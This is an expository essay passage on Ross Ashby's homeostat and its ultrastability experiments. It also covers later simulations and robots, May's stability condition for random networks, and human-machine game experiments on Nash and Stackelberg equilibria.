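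Unit 2 was safe because both magnets swing outwards together in an unstable loop like this one, so magnet 1 soon reaches its own limit and starts the search. Ashby remarks, when discussing habituation, that the homeostat's resting state is always at the centre. It therefore cannot reproduce the worked example of h and m, in which the person comes to rest outside the limit while the machine stays inside its own. The homeostat's success in bringing every unit within bounds is no evidence about pairs in which one party can be out of bounds without disturbing the other.

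Ashby got the same kind of compensation from a ring of three units. A uniselector controlled the effect of Unit 1 on Unit 2, and Ashby controlled the effect of Unit 2 on Unit 3. The effect of Unit 3 on Unit 1 was fixed so that magnet 1 moved the opposite way to magnet 3. When he pushed magnet 1 down, magnets 2 and 3 moved down too, and magnet 3 then drove magnet 1 back up. After he reversed the effect of Unit 2 on Unit 3, each push came back round the ring in its original direction and grew. The uniselector moved until the ring was stable again, and afterwards magnet 2 moved the opposite way to magnet 1.

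Ashby compared his reversal to training a rat to find food down the right fork of a maze, then moving it to a maze with food only down the left fork. He also compared it to two operations on monkeys. Marina detached two of the muscles that turn a monkey's eyeball and reattached them in crossed positions, so that the muscle that had turned the eye outwards now turned it inwards. Once the wound had healed, the monkey's two eyes still moved together. Sperry crossed the nerves to the muscles that bend and straighten a spider monkey's arm. The arm's movements were badly uncoordinated at first, but later the animal moved about almost normally. Ashby reasoned that, for the cortex, a crossed muscle is much like a lever that the animal must now push instead of pull.

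These operations show that animals can compensate for a reversal, but not that they do so by random trial. Ashby's explanation also assumes, as he stated, that the nervous system becomes excited enough to change its own settings when the eyes or limbs stop working together.

### Tying two magnets together

The commutators on the homeostat's front panel made reversing a connection an obvious test. After finishing the machine, Ashby also tested it with complications he had not thought of while building it. In one test, he started with three connected units in a stable state and joined magnets 1 and 2 with a light glass fibre so that they could move only together. This made the system unstable, and the uniselectors moved until it reached a new stable arrangement. It then recovered when he displaced a magnet. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again.

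Ashby thought this result was inevitable, though it would surprise a casual observer. The magnets' movement depends on everything that acts on them, including a fibre that was not part of the design. Since the machine discards settings that fail under the actual conditions, any setting it keeps must suit those conditions, however odd. Of his runs, this one gives the best evidence that the method can cope with something its designer did not foresee, though he had shown this for only one such constraint.

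The new settings kept the machine stable only while the fibre was in place. Pushing a magnet during that time showed that the machine was stable, but not that removing the fibre would make it unstable. Similarly, if a person has arranged a job around an AI system, the arrangement may survive every ordinary disturbance and still fail when the system is withdrawn.

### Ashby as trainer

In the training experiment, Ashby made himself part of the system. He defined punishment as stimulation strong enough to change step mechanisms in the nervous system. Reward usually means supplying something, such as food, whose absence would act as punishment. He thought reward involved specialized mechanisms that nobody yet understood, so he considered only punishment and assumed that training by reward was not essentially different.

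Ashby connected three units. In each test, he pushed magnet 1 and watched magnet 2. If magnet 2 moved the opposite way, he did nothing more. If it did not, he punished the machine by forcing magnet 3 to an extreme position, past its critical state. In the first test, magnet 2 moved the same way as magnet 1, so he forced magnet 3 over and the settings changed. In the second test, magnet 2 again moved the same way as magnet 1, and he repeated the punishment. In the third, fourth and fifth tests, magnet 2 moved the opposite way, as required.

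The punishment only made the settings change, without indicating what was wrong with the response, and Ashby's rule determined when the changes would stop. If about half the available settings gave the required movement, a machine that began with a wrong one would need two changes on average, the number this run took. The run shows that training can work this way, but the task may have been easy.

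Ashby distinguished two roles of an experimenter, who first decides the rules and then takes part in the experiment by obeying them. An obedient assistant who understood nothing, or a piece of apparatus, could take over the second role. In one experiment, a sheet of glass separated a pike from some minnows, and the pike hit the glass every time it dashed at them. The glass acted as the trainer, although it had no purpose and could not learn. Ashby noted in his journal that one part of an ultrastable system can act as trainer to another, and later that an observer who tries to control a variable may become part of the system.

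Training requires the animal's behaviour to affect what happens to it. Ashby illustrated this with an experiment by Culler and colleagues, who gave a dog a shock to the leg together with a tone. After a few sessions, the tone alone made the dog struggle and pull back its leg, but nothing it did affected the shock. The experimenters then gave the shock after the tone only if the dog did not raise its foot. The dog's general struggling soon narrowed to a precise lift of the leg.

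Ashby's session with the three units paired a person with a machine. Magnet 3's limit was the one that mattered, because forcing the magnet past it made the settings change. None of Ashby's own essential variables was at stake if the machine kept giving the wrong response, but he still got the response he wanted because his rule connected it to the machine's limit. He could have rewarded the opposite response the next day or switched the machine off, whereas the machine could change only its own settings.

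The homeostat therefore did the adapting, since Ashby's rule stayed the same throughout. He described training in general as an ultrastable system adapting to "another system of fixed characteristics". The fixed system can also be a machine. If an AI system keeps misinterpreting a request and its user tries different wordings until one works, the user is adapting to the system. The comparison is loose, because people can reason about which wording to try next. But the user may learn a habit that suits the system even though nobody meant to teach it.

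### The automatic pilot

The one-unit experiment is a laboratory version of the reversed automatic pilot. Ashby concluded from that comparison that an ordinary automatic pilot must be connected with care, but an ultrastable one "could safely be joined to the ailerons at random". He thought this ability to recover from wrong connections justified the name *ultrastable*.

The one-unit tracing gives a rough idea of whether "safely" is justified. After the second reversal, the unit tried three wrong settings before it reached a right one. With two or three seconds between moves, the fourth move came six to nine seconds after the first. An aircraft controlled this way would already have rolled to its limit by the first move, and would then have spent those six to nine seconds under three more wrong connections. It might survive this at high altitude, but not shortly after take-off. The mistakes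 did no harm in the homeostat because a magnet can swing to the end of its trough without damaging anything.

Ashby acknowledged the more general problem that trial and error cannot protect a system from a first mistake that is fatal. He imagined connecting the homeostat to a relay that did nothing until the machine reached one particular state, and then released a powerful spring that dragged the magnets away from their centres. The homeostat would do nothing to avoid that state, because nothing would go wrong until the machine reached it. Traps work on the same principle, and so does a stalking cat, which avoids alarming its prey until the last moment. People who poison vermin likewise try to make the first dose fatal.

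Ashby argued that such failures supported his theory because living things fail in the same situations. Animals spit out strychnine, which tastes bitter, but have no defence against a poison without taste or smell. He wanted to copy the brain, not improve on it, so he wanted his model to share its weaknesses. This argument is fairly weak, because any system that learns only from what it can sense would swallow a tasteless poison, whatever its internal mechanism. A shared failure supports Ashby's mechanism only if other plausible mechanisms would have avoided it.

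### The objection that it only searches at random

The audience at the ninth Macy conference, in March 1952, objected to the homeostat's undirected trials. Jeffrey Goldstein later made a related point when he introduced a reprint of Ashby's 1962 paper, writing that the homeostat reorganized purely through randomization at its upper level, not through an innate tendency to change itself. That description is consistent with Ashby's argument in the same paper that no system organizes itself without help.

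Ashby defended his approach by arguing that aimless change can produce adaptation if something rejects the bad results and keeps the good ones. He credited Jennings, who had studied *Stentor*, with grasping this, but pointed out that Jennings gave no physical reason why such selection should occur. The homeostat's relay provides one, because it moves the uniselector only while the magnet is too far out. Ashby knew that the idea resembled natural selection. According to the British Library (2016), he noted in 1945 that he had decided to follow in Darwin's footsteps, and he regarded a species' adaptation to its environment as a return to equilibrium that only looks purposeful.

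Random search troubled the Macy audience, but later researchers found it useful. Asaro (2006), in *Working Models and the Synthetic Method*, reports that Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, credited Ashby with originating the concept of random search that much of that research later used.

An experiment by Mowrer partly tests the defence. Mowrer put a rat in a box with a metal floor that could give it shocks and a pedal that stopped them. When the shocks began, the rat jumped, ran, squealed and bit the floor until it happened to press the pedal. Ashby claimed that an ultrastable system acting automatically would have gone through the same changes. His claim is plausible for the first success. But Mowrer's rats usually went straight to the pedal only after the tenth trial, whereas a homeostat that has reached a good setting responds correctly every time until something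 changes.

Ashby recognized that the homeostat does not improve gradually as animals do. In the one-unit run, three trials failed completely and the fourth succeeded completely, whereas a puppy becomes steadier on its legs day by day. He proposed to speed up the search by dividing the system into parts that settle separately, which also allows the whole to be partly adapted. This is a reasonable answer to both objections, but the homeostat's four units are fully connected rather than divided in this way. Their behaviour supports random search as a way of finding a first successful response, but does not explain how that response improves with practice.

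### The loss of earlier adaptations

The homeostat loses its earlier adaptations completely. When an old environment returns, the machine adapts to it no faster than it did the first time. Ashby counted this among the clearest differences between his machine and a living brain.

Ashby's own tracings already contained examples of the machine failing to go back to a setting that had worked. In the run with one unit, the second reversal restored the original connection, so the original setting would have worked again. But the uniselector had moved past it and needed four moves to find another, compared with one after the first reversal. With two units, adapting to the new connection took one move and adapting to the old one again took three. The second search was longer only by chance, but the failure to go back was part of the design.

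As a partial remedy, Ashby let the uniselectors operate while he reversed one commutator from time to time, so that two environments alternated. A setting that suits only one environment will be lost at the next reversal, and the machine will keep the first setting it finds that suits both. In the run he printed, reversing the commutator changed the settings at first. The second uniselector position then happened to be stable under both conditions, and further reversals changed nothing more. When Ashby pushed the magnets, they returned under both conditions, though in slightly different ways.

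Ashby found a parallel in snakes, whose way of moving works in both undergrowth and water. The remedy works only if a single solution suits both conditions. No such solution could have existed in the one-unit experiment, because a current that pushes the magnet back under one connection pushes it outwards under the other. If Ashby had kept reversing that connection, the unit would have had to search again after every reversal.

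A shared solution, when one exists, is a single compromise that works in all the environments, not a memory of a separate solution for each. A person who speaks French at work and English at home, by contrast, retains both languages and switches between them. Ashby did not claim that the remedy was enough. It still gave no gradual improvement, and it was far too slow for more than a few environments.

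### The objection that the designer chose the limits

Ashby built the homeostat to keep its magnets near the centre. He set the limit at 45 degrees and decided in each experiment which links could change by themselves. The machine found settings that met his criterion for success.

Ashby accepted that a system's goal depends on where its critical states lie, and he showed that an outsider can change the goal without moving those states, by changing how the system senses its environment. Suppose an ultrastable system must keep its main variables between 0 and 10, and can sense an outside quantity, a, only through a device that sends it the value 5a − 20. That value stays between 0 and 10 only if a stays between 4 and 6, so the system will keep a in that range. If someone adjusts the device to send 5a + 5 instead, the system will keep a between −1 and 1.

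Ashby's second example is a mobile system that seeks bright light. If it sees through a red filter, green light looks like darkness, so it will go to red places and avoid green ones. With a green filter, it does the opposite. In any coupled pair, one party's limits may govern the whole arrangement and still protect very little if the other party controls what reaches its senses. For example, a person who judges work only by an AI system's summary of it could be satisfied while the work gets worse.

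Ashby suggested that in animals, natural selection could set the limits by placing the critical states where they are useful. A mutation might give an organism one step-mechanism that changes before an essential variable passes the limit for survival. If the change affects how the organism deals with its surroundings, it may slightly improve the organism's chances. Later mutations can add more step-mechanisms, so an ultrastable animal could evolve gradually.

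This account of how limits might arise without a designer is plausible, but the homeostat cannot test it because Ashby set the machine's limits himself. The account also assumes that the animal with the step mechanism is the one that suffers the harm. If another party suffers the harm, this kind of selection gives no reason to expect the mechanism to respond in time.

### What a working machine proves

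The homeostat proves that a machine made of magnets, water, valves and switches can recover from reversed connections, and from at least one constraint its builder had not foreseen, without containing instructions for doing so. Asaro calls this a sufficiency argument because it shows that a certain kind of mechanism is enough to produce a kind of behaviour. He considers this form of argument fairly weak, but crucial in the 1940s, when a machine could refute the claim that only living things could behave in a particular way.

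Asaro also points out that the homeostat proved nothing theoretical that Ashby could not have shown with mathematics on paper. Ashby had the equations before he began designing the machine, and he spent several years trying to find a device that would obey them. His account of its purpose changed. In 1952 he called it an objective and independent test of his reasoning. In the corresponding chapter of the 1960 edition, *The Homeostat*, he explained that he had built it to display the properties of ultrastable systems.

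The later description is more accurate because the definition came before the machine. Building the homeostat did show that real parts, with friction and imperfect valves, could follow the equations closely enough. It also made the idea easier to grasp. In a passage that Asaro quotes, Ashby wrote that abstract statements about machines tend to be unconvincing, while watching a working model makes people think of further consequences.

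Ashby did not think a model had to resemble its subject in every way. Asaro quotes him as saying in 1972 that no electronic model of a cat's brain could be as true as another cat's brain, but that the second brain would be useless as a model because it would be just as hard to study. A wax model might show the brain's anatomy, and a suitably shaped jelly might show how the brain vibrates after a blow, but neither would be the one true model. By this standard, the homeostat is a good model of how a system can find stability by changing its own settings, but a poor model of memory or gradual learning.

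The runs do not show whether living brains work in this way, because other mechanisms might produce the same behaviour. They also do not show what happens in much larger systems, which researchers later explored with software versions of the machine. The homeostat shows least about conflict between coupled systems. Every magnet has its resting place at the centre, and all four can be there at once, so Ashby's published runs never put two units in a position where one could stay within its limits only if the other did not.

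## Computer simulations and robots based on the homeostat

Ashby built four units, each of which needed its own coils, valve and trough of water. In software, a programmer can add more units with little extra work, repeat a run thousands of times with different random settings, cut a single connection, and record every variable. Researchers have used simulations to study how the chance of stability changes as a network grows, and whether a system that keeps its internal variables within limits will also do anything useful.

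Williams (2006), in *Homeostatic Adaptive Networks*, compares much of this work to a thought experiment. Someone who thinks they know how birds form flocks can program the rules and see whether the simulated birds flock. If they do, the explanation is consistent and a field biologist can test it; otherwise, it is missing something. Neither result proves anything about real birds. Williams exempts the software homeostat from this comparison because, in line with Ashby's and Turing's view, it is itself an ultrastable system rather than a representation of one.

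### The homeostat in software

Williams found that the time his simulated homeostat took to settle depended on the number of units and how tight their limits were. A random setting works only if it brings every unit within its limits, so adding units or tightening limits should leave fewer settings that work. Because the experimenter chooses the limits, the settling time in one simulation is a poor guide to the settling time in another with different limits.

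Stefano Franchi re-created the homeostat as part of an argument about Ashby's philosophy. In *Homeostats for the 21st Century?* (2013), he pointed out that researchers had built ultrastability into modern neural-network models but neglected Ashby's far more controversial view that adaptation to the environment governs everything living things do. On Franchi's reading, this view makes organisms passive and directed from outside. *Interpreting Ashby*, a commentary on Franchi's article, agrees that the second edition of *Design for a Brain* supports this reading but finds that the first edition allows the opposite one. It also warns against treating the homeostat as Ashby's final position or as an adequate model of the brain.

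Running the machine again cannot settle this dispute. Ashby designed the homeostat to stay at rest until something disturbs it, so a faithful simulation will do the same whether or not animals do. An animal that has to find its next meal before it starves cannot keep its essential variables within limits by waiting.

### A homeostat on wheels

Ashby's example of a light-seeking machine was a homeostat that could move around. Steve Battle, a computer scientist at the University of the West of England, tried the idea in simulation and then built a robot. As Battle, in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, explains, the robot's program solves Ashby's own equation of motion many times a second. With the constants for force and drag both set to 1, the equation for unit i is:

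d²xᵢ/dt² = aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢₙxₙ − dxᵢ/dt

Here xᵢ is unit i's output, which was the position of a magnet in the original machine. The number aᵢₖ is the strength and direction of unit k's effect on unit i, and the last term is drag. A random search replaces some of the a's whenever an essential variable goes out of bounds.

The robot has two units, each of which drives one wheel motor at a speed from −1 (full reverse) to +1 (full forward). Four photocells around the body detect the direction of a single lamp and the overall brightness. Brightness is the main essential variable, and Battle also gave the motors limits so that they would not jam at full speed. He set each trial at three seconds and counted a setting as stable if it lasted for twenty trials, or one minute.

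Battle also gave the robot two built-in routines. If it hits the lamp, it backs away for a second, and if it strays too far, it returns to a fixed distance from the lamp. Either event leads to new random settings. These routines protect the robot from bad settings, which the random search alone would not do.

The two units have no direct connection. The left motor can affect the right one only by moving the robot, which changes the light on the photocells that feed both units. Two parts can therefore settle together through a shared environment. The program also replaces the settings of both units when the brightness falls too low.

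The robot found many stable settings. In many of them it spun on the spot, since staying in one place is often the easiest way to keep the brightness steady. Battle called these solutions degenerate. He was more interested in a setting that made the robot circle the lamp in reverse about once every 6.7 seconds, with the lamp always on its right. In the equations for this setting, he found an equilibrium with the left motor at full reverse and the right motor at a tenth of that speed. He found none with the lamp on the left, so the setting works only when the lamp is on the robot's right.

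Spinning satisfied the robot's limits on brightness and motor output as well as circling did. Ashby had imagined a machine that seeks light, but these limits require only that the robot not lose the light or jam its motors. To make it approach the lamp, an engineer would have to make some essential variable depend on approaching. The circling robot shows that an arrangement of units and connections that worked in simulation can also work in hardware, but one successful orbit does not show how often a random search would find another.

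The simulation in *Ashby's mobile homeostat* (Battle, 2014) gave more general results. Adding units increased the time to reach equilibrium, and removing internal connections reduced it. Battle relates both results to the law of requisite variety, but that law alone is not enough to predict how long a random search will take. A simpler explanation is that each extra unit must also stay within its limits, while each missing connection removes one way for a unit to disturb another. The direction of both effects agrees with Williams's result and with Ashby's argument for loosely joined parts. How steeply the time rises will depend on the range of settings, the limits and the length of each trial.

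### The chance that a random network is stable

In 1952 Ashby left open how the chance of stability falls as a random network grows. In 1970 he and M. R. Gardner tested this on a computer, using random linear networks of 4, 7 and 10 variables.

Left alone, each variable in these networks would return to rest at a rate of about 0.55. The variables had random effects on one another, positive or negative, with a mean square of 1/3, the value for numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1. Gardner and Ashby varied the *connectance*, the share of possible links that are present, and calculated how often the networks were stable.

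The two-variable case can be checked by hand. If the variables' effects on each other are a and b, the pair is stable when ab is less than 0.55², or about 0.30. Half of all random pairs have effects of opposite sign, so ab is negative and the pair is stable. About two-thirds of the remaining pairs are also stable because their product is below the threshold. In total, about 83 per cent of fully connected pairs are stable.

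Gardner and Ashby found that larger networks were much less likely to be stable once they had many links. The chance of stability stayed high while the connectance was low, then fell sharply as they added links. They suggested that any large system connected at random would be stable up to some critical connectance and then suddenly become unstable, but they were extrapolating from a trend in networks of no more than ten variables. In *On the synthesis of general systems*, Weintraub and Makridakis (1971) found mathematically that the probability of stability in linear systems decreases exponentially with the number of variables.

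In 1972 Robert May, a physicist who was turning to ecology, worked out where the drop should occur in a large network. He considered n species whose populations have been slightly disturbed from equilibrium. Each population would recover at rate 1 if the others had no effect on it. Any species affects any other with probability C, the connectance. When there is an effect, it is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its typical strength (strictly, its root mean square) is α. May found that a large network is almost certainly stable if

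α√(nC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if α√(nC) is greater than 1. The larger the network, the sharper the change.

The condition comes from the network's eigenvalues. Each pattern of disturbance has an eigenvalue, and the pattern dies away if the eigenvalue's real part is negative and grows if it is positive. In a large network, the random effects alone give eigenvalues that fill a disc of radius α√(nC) around zero. Each species' own recovery shifts this disc one unit in the negative direction. Every eigenvalue then has a negative real part if the radius is less than 1, but some have positive real parts if it is greater than 1.

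With a typical strength of 0.1, a fully connected network stays stable with up to about 100 variables, or about 1,000 if only one in ten of the possible links is present. Strength matters more than the number of links, because doubling α has the same effect as quadrupling the connectance. May concluded that species that interact with many others should interact weakly, and he quoted an ecologist's observation that this is often true in nature. He warned that this conclusion had only qualitative significance.

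He also used Gardner and Ashby's results to compare two ways of arranging the same number of links among twelve species. He put the chance of stability at essentially zero if 15 per cent of the possible links were present and spread at random. If the species formed three separate groups of four, each with a connectance of 45 per cent, the chance was 35 per cent.

May's condition does not explain this result, although it looks like strong support for Ashby's loosely joined parts. The product nC is 1.8 in both cases (12 × 0.15 for the whole network and 4 × 0.45 for each group), so both fall on the unstable side of the condition. The separate groups are stable more often because they are small. The threshold is sharp only in large networks, and a group of four past the threshold is still stable about 70 per cent of the time, so all three groups are stable together about 35 per cent of the time.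 Dividing a very large random network into groups that are still very large would not help in this way.

### What the stability condition leaves out

May's condition fails for some kinds of random network. *The stability of large random matrices and their products* gives counter-examples to his claim and to a later version by H. M. Hastings. The condition remains a good guide for large networks whose effects are drawn independently from an ordinary distribution, such as a bell curve.

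The links in real networks are rarely independent in this sense. A predator's effect on its prey is negative and the prey's effect on the predator is positive, so the two links have opposite signs. Ashby's two-unit run needed this arrangement to settle, and a network with many such pairs can remain stable with more links, or stronger ones, than May's condition allows. The condition is also local, meaning that it applies only to small disturbances, and a network that recovers from these may not recover from a large one.

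A more serious omission is that May's condition covers only whether a network returns to its resting point, not whether the essential variables are within their limits at that point. Suppose that α√(nC) is 0.9, so that a large network is stable, and that a steady outside pressure on each variable would move it by 1 if it stood alone. The effects of this pressure also pass along the links between variables, and each further step multiplies their mean square by 0.9², or 0.81, on average. The total is 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.3, so a typical variable rests about 2.3 (the square root of 5.3) away from normal. If the limits were at ±2, many variables would be permanently out of bounds even though the network meets May's condition.

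The worked example of the person and the machine had the same fault with only two variables. In a larger network the cause would be harder to find, because most of the displacement would come indirectly through other variables. Weaker coupling reduces this problem. At α√(nC) = 0.5, well short of instability, the typical displacement is only 1.15.

### A robot with its left and right sensors swapped

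Linear networks can only settle or fail to settle. Ezequiel Di Paolo studied a simulated robot that also had a task to perform. *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000) reports what happened when he swapped the left and right sides of the robot's vision. He based the experiment on work by the psychologist J. G. Taylor, who had used Ashby's theory to explain how people adapt to spectacles that distort their view.

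The robot's task was *phototaxis*, or moving towards a light. A network of simulated neurons connected its sensors to its motors, and each neuron had a permitted range of activity. A neuron's connections stayed fixed while its activity was within this range and began to change when its activity became too high or too low. The neurons' activity levels acted as the essential variables, and the connections took the place of the uniselectors. The changes were local, as in Ashby's multistable system, since changes to a neuron's connections depended only on that neuron's own activity.

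Di Paolo used artificial evolution to produce the connections rather than designing them himself. In this method, a program scores a population of robots, breeds from the better ones with small random changes, and repeats this over many generations. Robots scored higher for reaching a series of lights and for keeping their neurons within range. They had normal vision throughout their evolution, so selection never favoured an ability to cope with inversion.

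When Di Paolo swapped the sensors, the robots could no longer reach the light. In most cases this also drove the neurons out of range, and the connections began to change. After what he called "long periods of maladaptation", the robots moved towards the light again. They also eventually recovered from drastic changes to the strength of their sensors and motors. He described these results as promising but preliminary.

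This recovery is more impressive than the homeostat's after Ashby reversed a connection. The homeostat regained the condition for which Ashby had set its limits, whereas Di Paolo's robot regained its ability to approach the light even though none of its neurons registered whether it was getting nearer, so its connections changed without that information.

### The speed of recovery

In *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions* (2010), Santos, Husbands and Froese showed how a similar robot recovered. Its network had three neurons, each connected to the others and to itself. A neuron's connections could change only when its activity minus a fixed amount was outside the range from −2 to 2. The researchers swapped the sensors every 250 seconds for 15,000 seconds, giving the robot thirty periods of normal vision and thirty of inverted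 vision.

In the first inverted period, the robot kept turning on the spot and hardly approached the light. Its score for reaching the light under inverted vision then rose steadily from near zero over the first 10,000 seconds, half of which it spent with normal vision. Recovery therefore took about 5,000 seconds of inverted vision, which would be too long for a robot in serious danger. The task allowed 250 seconds to reach a light.

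The score for internal stability rose later, mostly between 5,000 and 10,000 seconds. For much of the recovery, the robot was getting better at reaching the light while its neurons still counted as unstable. Santos and colleagues explain that behaviour improved as the neurons moved towards the permitted range, but the stability score improved only once the neurons began to enter it.

The scoring rule also affects what "stable" means here. With three neurons and ten time steps a second, the neurons can be out of range up to 7,500 times in each period. The robot still scored about 0.98 out of 1 for stability when they were out of range 200 times. A stricter rule would have made the same robot look unstable for longer.

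Once the robot had adapted, it could reach the light with normal or inverted vision, and switching between them no longer drove its neurons out of range. The homeostat did something similar only when a single setting happened to suit both positions of a commutator. Adapting to inverted vision also changed the network's pattern of activity under normal vision. The robot still reached the light as well as before, so this change was not visible in its behaviour.

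The study's 10,000 runs of its best robot are enough to show how reliably this one network recovers, but not how common such networks are.

### When stable neurons are not enough

Di Paolo's mechanism can restore phototaxis only if moving the wrong way drives the neurons out of range, because otherwise no connection will change. The neurons must also have no way to return to range before phototaxis is restored, because the connections stop changing once the neurons are back in range, whatever the robot is doing. A robot sitting in the dark could in principle have stable neurons, just as Battle's robot could satisfy all its limits by spinning.

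Di Paolo's own results suggest that the first requirement can fail. He found that losing the light pushed the neurons out of range in most but not all cases. If the neurons stay within range after the sensors have been swapped, the mechanism isn't triggered, and the robot will keep missing the light.

Evolution made these failures less likely. Robots that kept their neurons in range while reaching the light had more descendants, so the surviving networks tended to be stable when phototaxis was working. This didn't guarantee that they would be unstable when phototaxis failed, so Santos and his colleagues included that connection in their scoring. During the first half of its life, a robot with inverted vision scored better if it failed to reach the light and its neurons were unstable. During the second half, it scored better if it reached the light and its neurons were stable. They also stated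 their assumption that unfamiliar conditions trigger instability. Their experiment shows that evolution can produce a network in which instability leads to useful change, but not that instability usually has that effect.

Di Paolo raised a related difficulty in his lectures on Ashby. A system should die when an essential variable goes out of bounds, so if it survives, it is unclear in what sense the variable was essential. When one of the robot's neurons becomes too active, the only effect is that its connections change. The permitted range matters only because evolution has made it a rough sign of success at something else.

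In an animal, pain is a sign of this kind, and natural selection keeps it roughly matched to injury. When a person uses an AI system, the sign that prompts a change is often annoyance, for example at a slow or clumsy answer. A fluent but wrong answer may cause no annoyance, which leaves the person no reason to change how they use the system. No long history of selection has linked a user's comfort to the accuracy of the answers. The two go together only when someone checks the answers or the mistakes soon become obvious.

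One response is to tie the internal variables more directly to what the system does. *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour* (Di Paolo and Iizuka, 2007) describes a later model in which the neurons' activity and the robot's behaviour constrain each other. The designer still has to decide how the two affect each other, and a different choice could make a different behaviour the stable one.

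## Laboratory experiments with people and adaptive machines

A person using an adaptive machine has a partner that keeps adjusting in return, unlike a simulated robot whose world changes only when a researcher changes it. Several research groups have studied such pairs in experiments, where they can choose how fast and by what method the machine adapts, then observe which equilibrium the pair reaches. None of them used a homeostat. Some of their machines improved by small calculated steps and others stayed fixed, but none jumped to a random setting when a variable crossed a limit, so the experiments give no evidence about whether people are ultrastable. They do measure how well an equilibrium suits the person and how this depends on the way the machine adapts.

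### A game with a hidden partner

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, ran three online experiments with 20 people in each. Chasnov and colleagues published the study in the journal *Scientific Reports* in August 2025. A participant moved a cursor left or right and tried to keep a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the cursor's position, h, and on a number, m, that a machine controlled and the participant could not see. The machine had a cost of its own to reduce. The two costs were:

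person's cost = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

machine's cost = ½m² + h² − hm

The person's cost is zero at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, and the machine's is zero at h = 0 and m = 0. Their interests partly conflict, and neither can reach its best point by changing only its own action.

At the Nash equilibrium, each party's action is the best reply to the other's. The machine's cost is lowest when m = h for any given h, and the person's is lowest when h = m/3 − 2/15 for any given m. Both conditions hold only at h = m = −0.2, where the person's cost is 0.144 and the machine's is 0.020.

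At the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium, the person, as leader, chooses knowing that the machine will reply with m = h. Putting m = h into the person's cost gives 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2. The person's cost there is 0.080, which is 44 per cent less than at the Nash equilibrium, while the machine's is unchanged at 0.020. In a game of this kind, leading never leaves the leader worse off than at the Nash equilibrium, but it can hurt the follower.

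The Nash equilibrium is therefore stable and wasteful, since the person could do much better without the machine doing any worse. Pairs of people can get stuck in the same way. Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, had two people play movement versions of games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by acting selfishly although both would gain by cooperating. The pairs mostly settled at Nash equilibria. When one person played both sides, with one hand for each, they found cooperative solutions, so the difficulty of the movements did not explain the pairs' failure to cooperate. Each member of a pair felt only their own penalty, while a person playing both sides felt both.

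### Why a faster machine favoured the person

In the first experiment, the machine adjusted only its action. It used *gradient descent*, a method that repeatedly moves a quantity a short way in the direction that reduces a cost. With these costs, each step moved m a fixed fraction of the way towards h. Chasnov and colleagues tested seven fractions between 0 and 1, giving every participant two 40-second trials with each. The machine copied the person's action at every step when the fraction was 1, and did not adapt when it was 0, staying at its Nash action of −0.2. They reversed left and right at random between trials so that nobody could memorize a good position.

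As the machine became faster, the participants' typical actions moved from the Nash equilibrium to the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium. With the fixed machine, their actions differed significantly from the Stackelberg equilibrium but not from Nash, and with the fastest machine the reverse was true. The result with the fixed machine was almost guaranteed, because anyone who minimizes the bar against a machine fixed at −0.2 must also end at −0.2. The result with the fastest machine is more informative, because it means that the person got the better outcome despite being by far the slower of the two.

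Speed alone doesn't usually move an equilibrium, as the linear equations for h and m showed. Chasnov and colleagues point out that speed wouldn't have moved it here either if the participants had also used gradient descent, treating the machine's action as fixed at each step. Instead, participants apparently moved the cursor, watched the bar, and kept the changes that made it shorter.

This method gives different results with slow and fast machines. Suppose that both parties are at −0.2 and the person tries −0.1. If the machine has not yet reacted, the person's cost rises from 0.144 to 0.149, and the person goes back. If the machine follows at once, the cost falls to 0.116, and the person keeps going. The fast machine has already reacted when the person judges the move, so the person leads without knowing that the machine is following.

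Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, built this behaviour into a simulated user. The program tries a small move in one direction and the opposite move in the other, lets the AI respond to each for a few steps, and then shifts towards whichever cost less. Applied to the costs in Chasnov's game, the same reasoning predicts the outcomes at intermediate speeds. If the machine covers a fraction s of its full response before the person judges a move, the pair comes to rest at

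h = (22s/75 − 2/15) / (2/3 + 2s/15)

Setting s = 0 gives the Nash value of −0.2, and s = 1 gives the Stackelberg value of 0.2. A machine that has made half its response leaves the pair near 0.02, with a cost to the person of about 0.093. The outcome therefore depends on how fast the machine responds relative to how long the person waits before judging each move. Someone who waited longer could get the same benefit from a slower machine.

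In their own experiments, Isa and colleagues used new games in which at least one party controlled two quantities. Thirty people played each version. A faster AI again moved the outcome from the Nash equilibrium towards the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium. The participants' costs fell while the AI's stayed about the same.

The researchers also tried giving people more information. Most participants saw a circle whose size showed their current cost. Another 30 saw a grid of 49 shaded dots around the cursor, which showed what their cost would be at nearby positions. The extra information moved the outcome back towards the Nash equilibrium, which is worse for the person. The dots were correct only for the AI's current action, so a person who followed them was choosing the best position as if the AI would not respond.

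The sampling rate may explain part of that difference. The program took 60 samples a second with the circle and 24 with the dots. If the AI updated once per sample, as the published algorithm indicates, it adapted two and a half times slower with the dots at the same nominal speed, and a slower AI also shifts the outcome toward the Nash equilibrium. An experiment that held the update rate constant would separate the two effects.

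### A machine that changes its rule

The fast machine in the first experiment always replied in the same way. In the other two experiments, Chasnov and colleagues let the machine change its *policy*, the rule that determines its reply to each of the person's actions. The policy was a straight line, m = Lh plus a constant. Each machine began with the copying rule, L = 1, which leads to the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium.

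The machine in the second experiment estimated how the person reacted to it. Trials lasted 20 seconds and came in pairs. In the second trial, the machine shifted its policy by a constant and measured how far the person's typical action moved relative to its own. It then adopted the policy that would be best if the person kept reacting the same way. Against the copying rule, a person who minimizes the bar moves 0.2 to the left for every 1 that the machine's action moves to the right. The machine's best reply is to raise L from 1 to about 1.17. But the new rule changes how the person reacts, so the machine has to measure again. In theory, the process ends with L at about 1.35 and the person moving 0.54 to the left for every 1. Each party then correctly expects how the other will react, which economists call a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium.

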